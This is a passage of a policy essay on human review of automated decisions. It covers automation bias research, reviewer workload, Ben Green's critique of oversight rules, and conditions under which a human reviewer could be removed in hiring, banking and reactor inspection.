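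Explanations have a mixed record too. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their accuracy fell significantly when the AI recommended the wrong treatment and gave a simple explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that may account for such differences. In that research, explanations reduced overreliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. A recruiter can check the explanation "no forklift licence found" by looking for the licence, but has nothing to check if the explanation is "low resourcefulness".

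Much of this research used people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts doing their own kind of work, and among the other nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker in studies that did the same. But expertise does not fully prevent automation bias. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, wrong AI suggestions made 27 radiologists significantly less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their experience.

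The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistake if the correction took extra work. Many review screens discourage corrections in this way, because approving takes one click and overriding requires a written reason. An organisation could ask for a short reason in both cases, or at least in a random sample of approvals.

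There is less direct evidence on how many cases a person should review in a day. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) reports a study of airport officers in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial fall was 2%, but detection fell faster as the shift went on. The EDPS recommends a maximum quota for each shift, without giving a figure, and no other tasks during review. An organisation could set a quota by finding when its reviewers start to miss more planted errors.

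### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

All of these improvements rest on the assumption that a person belongs in the process. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that by treating this oversight as reliable, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

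The argument is that reviewers not only miss errors but also make unreliable software easier to justify. An agency that proposed to let such software cut off people's benefits would face obvious objections. Adding a reviewer appears to answer those objections but leaves the software unchanged. The agency and the supplier can then blame the reviewer for a bad result. Telling reviewers to override the software more often does not solve the problem, because they may override it in the wrong cases.

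Two of the EDPS's examples fit this well. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019) matched tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume. In Poland, a system sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they were overworked, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

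Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, considering factors such as how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wanted to rely on human review, it would need evidence that people can do that particular job. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to adopt the algorithm.

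The proposal concerns governments, and the public doesn't vote on a bank's fraud model, but the requirement for evidence could easily apply to banks too. A bank's board or regulator could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the bank had shown what share of planted errors its reviewers catch. Green is also right about what usually goes wrong. Hindi's *Green* (2025) quotes him as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule", which is the condition most of the experiments above give reason to worry about.

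The EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still supports human review. It says that a human check cannot compensate for a defective system, and that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously. It also discusses a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux for "institutionalised distrust", under which organisations would rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish tests of how well the oversight works. This is close to Green's demand for evidence, though Green wants the evidence before anyone adopts the system.

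### What a reviewer may add besides accuracy

Defenders of review reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) acknowledges that people may be ineffective supervisors, but also discusses aims such as safety and trust. It sets four conditions for effective oversight, which the EDPS adopts: the overseer must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, be free to use their own judgement, and intend to do the job properly.

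One purpose of human review is accountability, because a named person who approves each decision has to answer for it. This works for an engineer who directs the inspection and can order a full reading, but works badly for an analyst with two minutes per alert, who would be blamed for a workload that somebody else set. An organisation can also be accountable for a fully automated decision, so accountability requires a responsible person or body, but not always a reviewer for each case.

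A second reply is that people deserve to be heard. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from human dignity that people should keep the final say, or at least a right of review, over decisions on matters such as employment and credit. I can think of no experiment that could refute this argument, because it does not depend on reviewers being more accurate than software.

 

But it supports some kinds of review much better than others. Candidates get a hearing if they can explain a gap in their CV on appeal, but not if a manager silently confirms a red mark. A phone call from a fraud analyst also gives the customer a hearing.

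The best argument for keeping people in engineering inspection is that they may notice unfamiliar problems that software misses, such as the pipe cracks that the model trained on saw cuts overlooked. But they can do this only if they see the unfamiliar cases. The EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to recognise when a case is beyond their capabilities, so a reviewer who sees only the cases that the software refers may never see the ones it misses.

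### What would justify removing the person

Four conditions together would make a reasonable case for removing a reviewer:

- The software alone makes no more harmful errors than the software and reviewer together, including in each group of people affected.
- The organisation has a way to keep finding the software's errors afterwards.
- Anyone wrongly affected can find out and get the decision reversed before it does lasting harm.
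- The law and any professional rules allow it.

The best way to test the first condition is to send some randomly chosen cases through without review. Suppose reviewed decisions are wrong 2% of the time and the organisation would accept at most 3%. If the software alone is just as good as reviewed decisions, the organisation would need about 2,400 cases in each group for an 80% chance of showing that the software's error rate is within the 3% limit. Where an unreviewed error could be serious, the reviewer can also decide those cases in secret, so that the organisation can compare the results without acting on the software's answer.

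Failing this test does not automatically justify the existing review. If reviewers catch only 10% of planted errors and the software is too unreliable to run alone, the organisation has to improve the review or the software, or stop using the software. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in use until its developers have fixed it.

An employer that wants to reject everyone below a pass mark on a fit score would fail the first condition today, because it does not know how the rejected candidates would have performed. Interviewing a random sample of them could provide the evidence. The third condition is also hard to meet, because a candidate cannot easily show that a personality score is wrong. UK law would still allow the employer to automate the rejections with safeguards, and those safeguards might help candidates more than a review by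 managers who only glance at the red marks.

A bank has a much stronger case for doing without human review if it wants software to hold a suspicious payment for an hour while it asks the customer to confirm it. An analyst could not make the initial decision quickly enough, the bank soon learns about many of its mistakes, and an honest customer usually loses only a little time. The bank would have to track later fraud reports as well as confirmations, because a customer deceived by a criminal may confirm the payment. It would also need staff who could release urgent payments promptly. The case weakens the longer the money stays blocked, and it does not extend to freezing the whole account for days, as happened to Isabel.

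On present evidence, a power company would not meet the conditions for letting software dismiss flagged indications in a reactor head without an analyst. Existing tests mainly show that the software can flag flaws, not that it can safely dismiss a flag. Once the software was in use, its errors might stay hidden until a leak. The company would also gain little, because reviewing the flags took only about five hours in EPRI's American trial. Analysts can be wrong too, as they were at Palisades, but that is a reason to improve their review rather than remove it.
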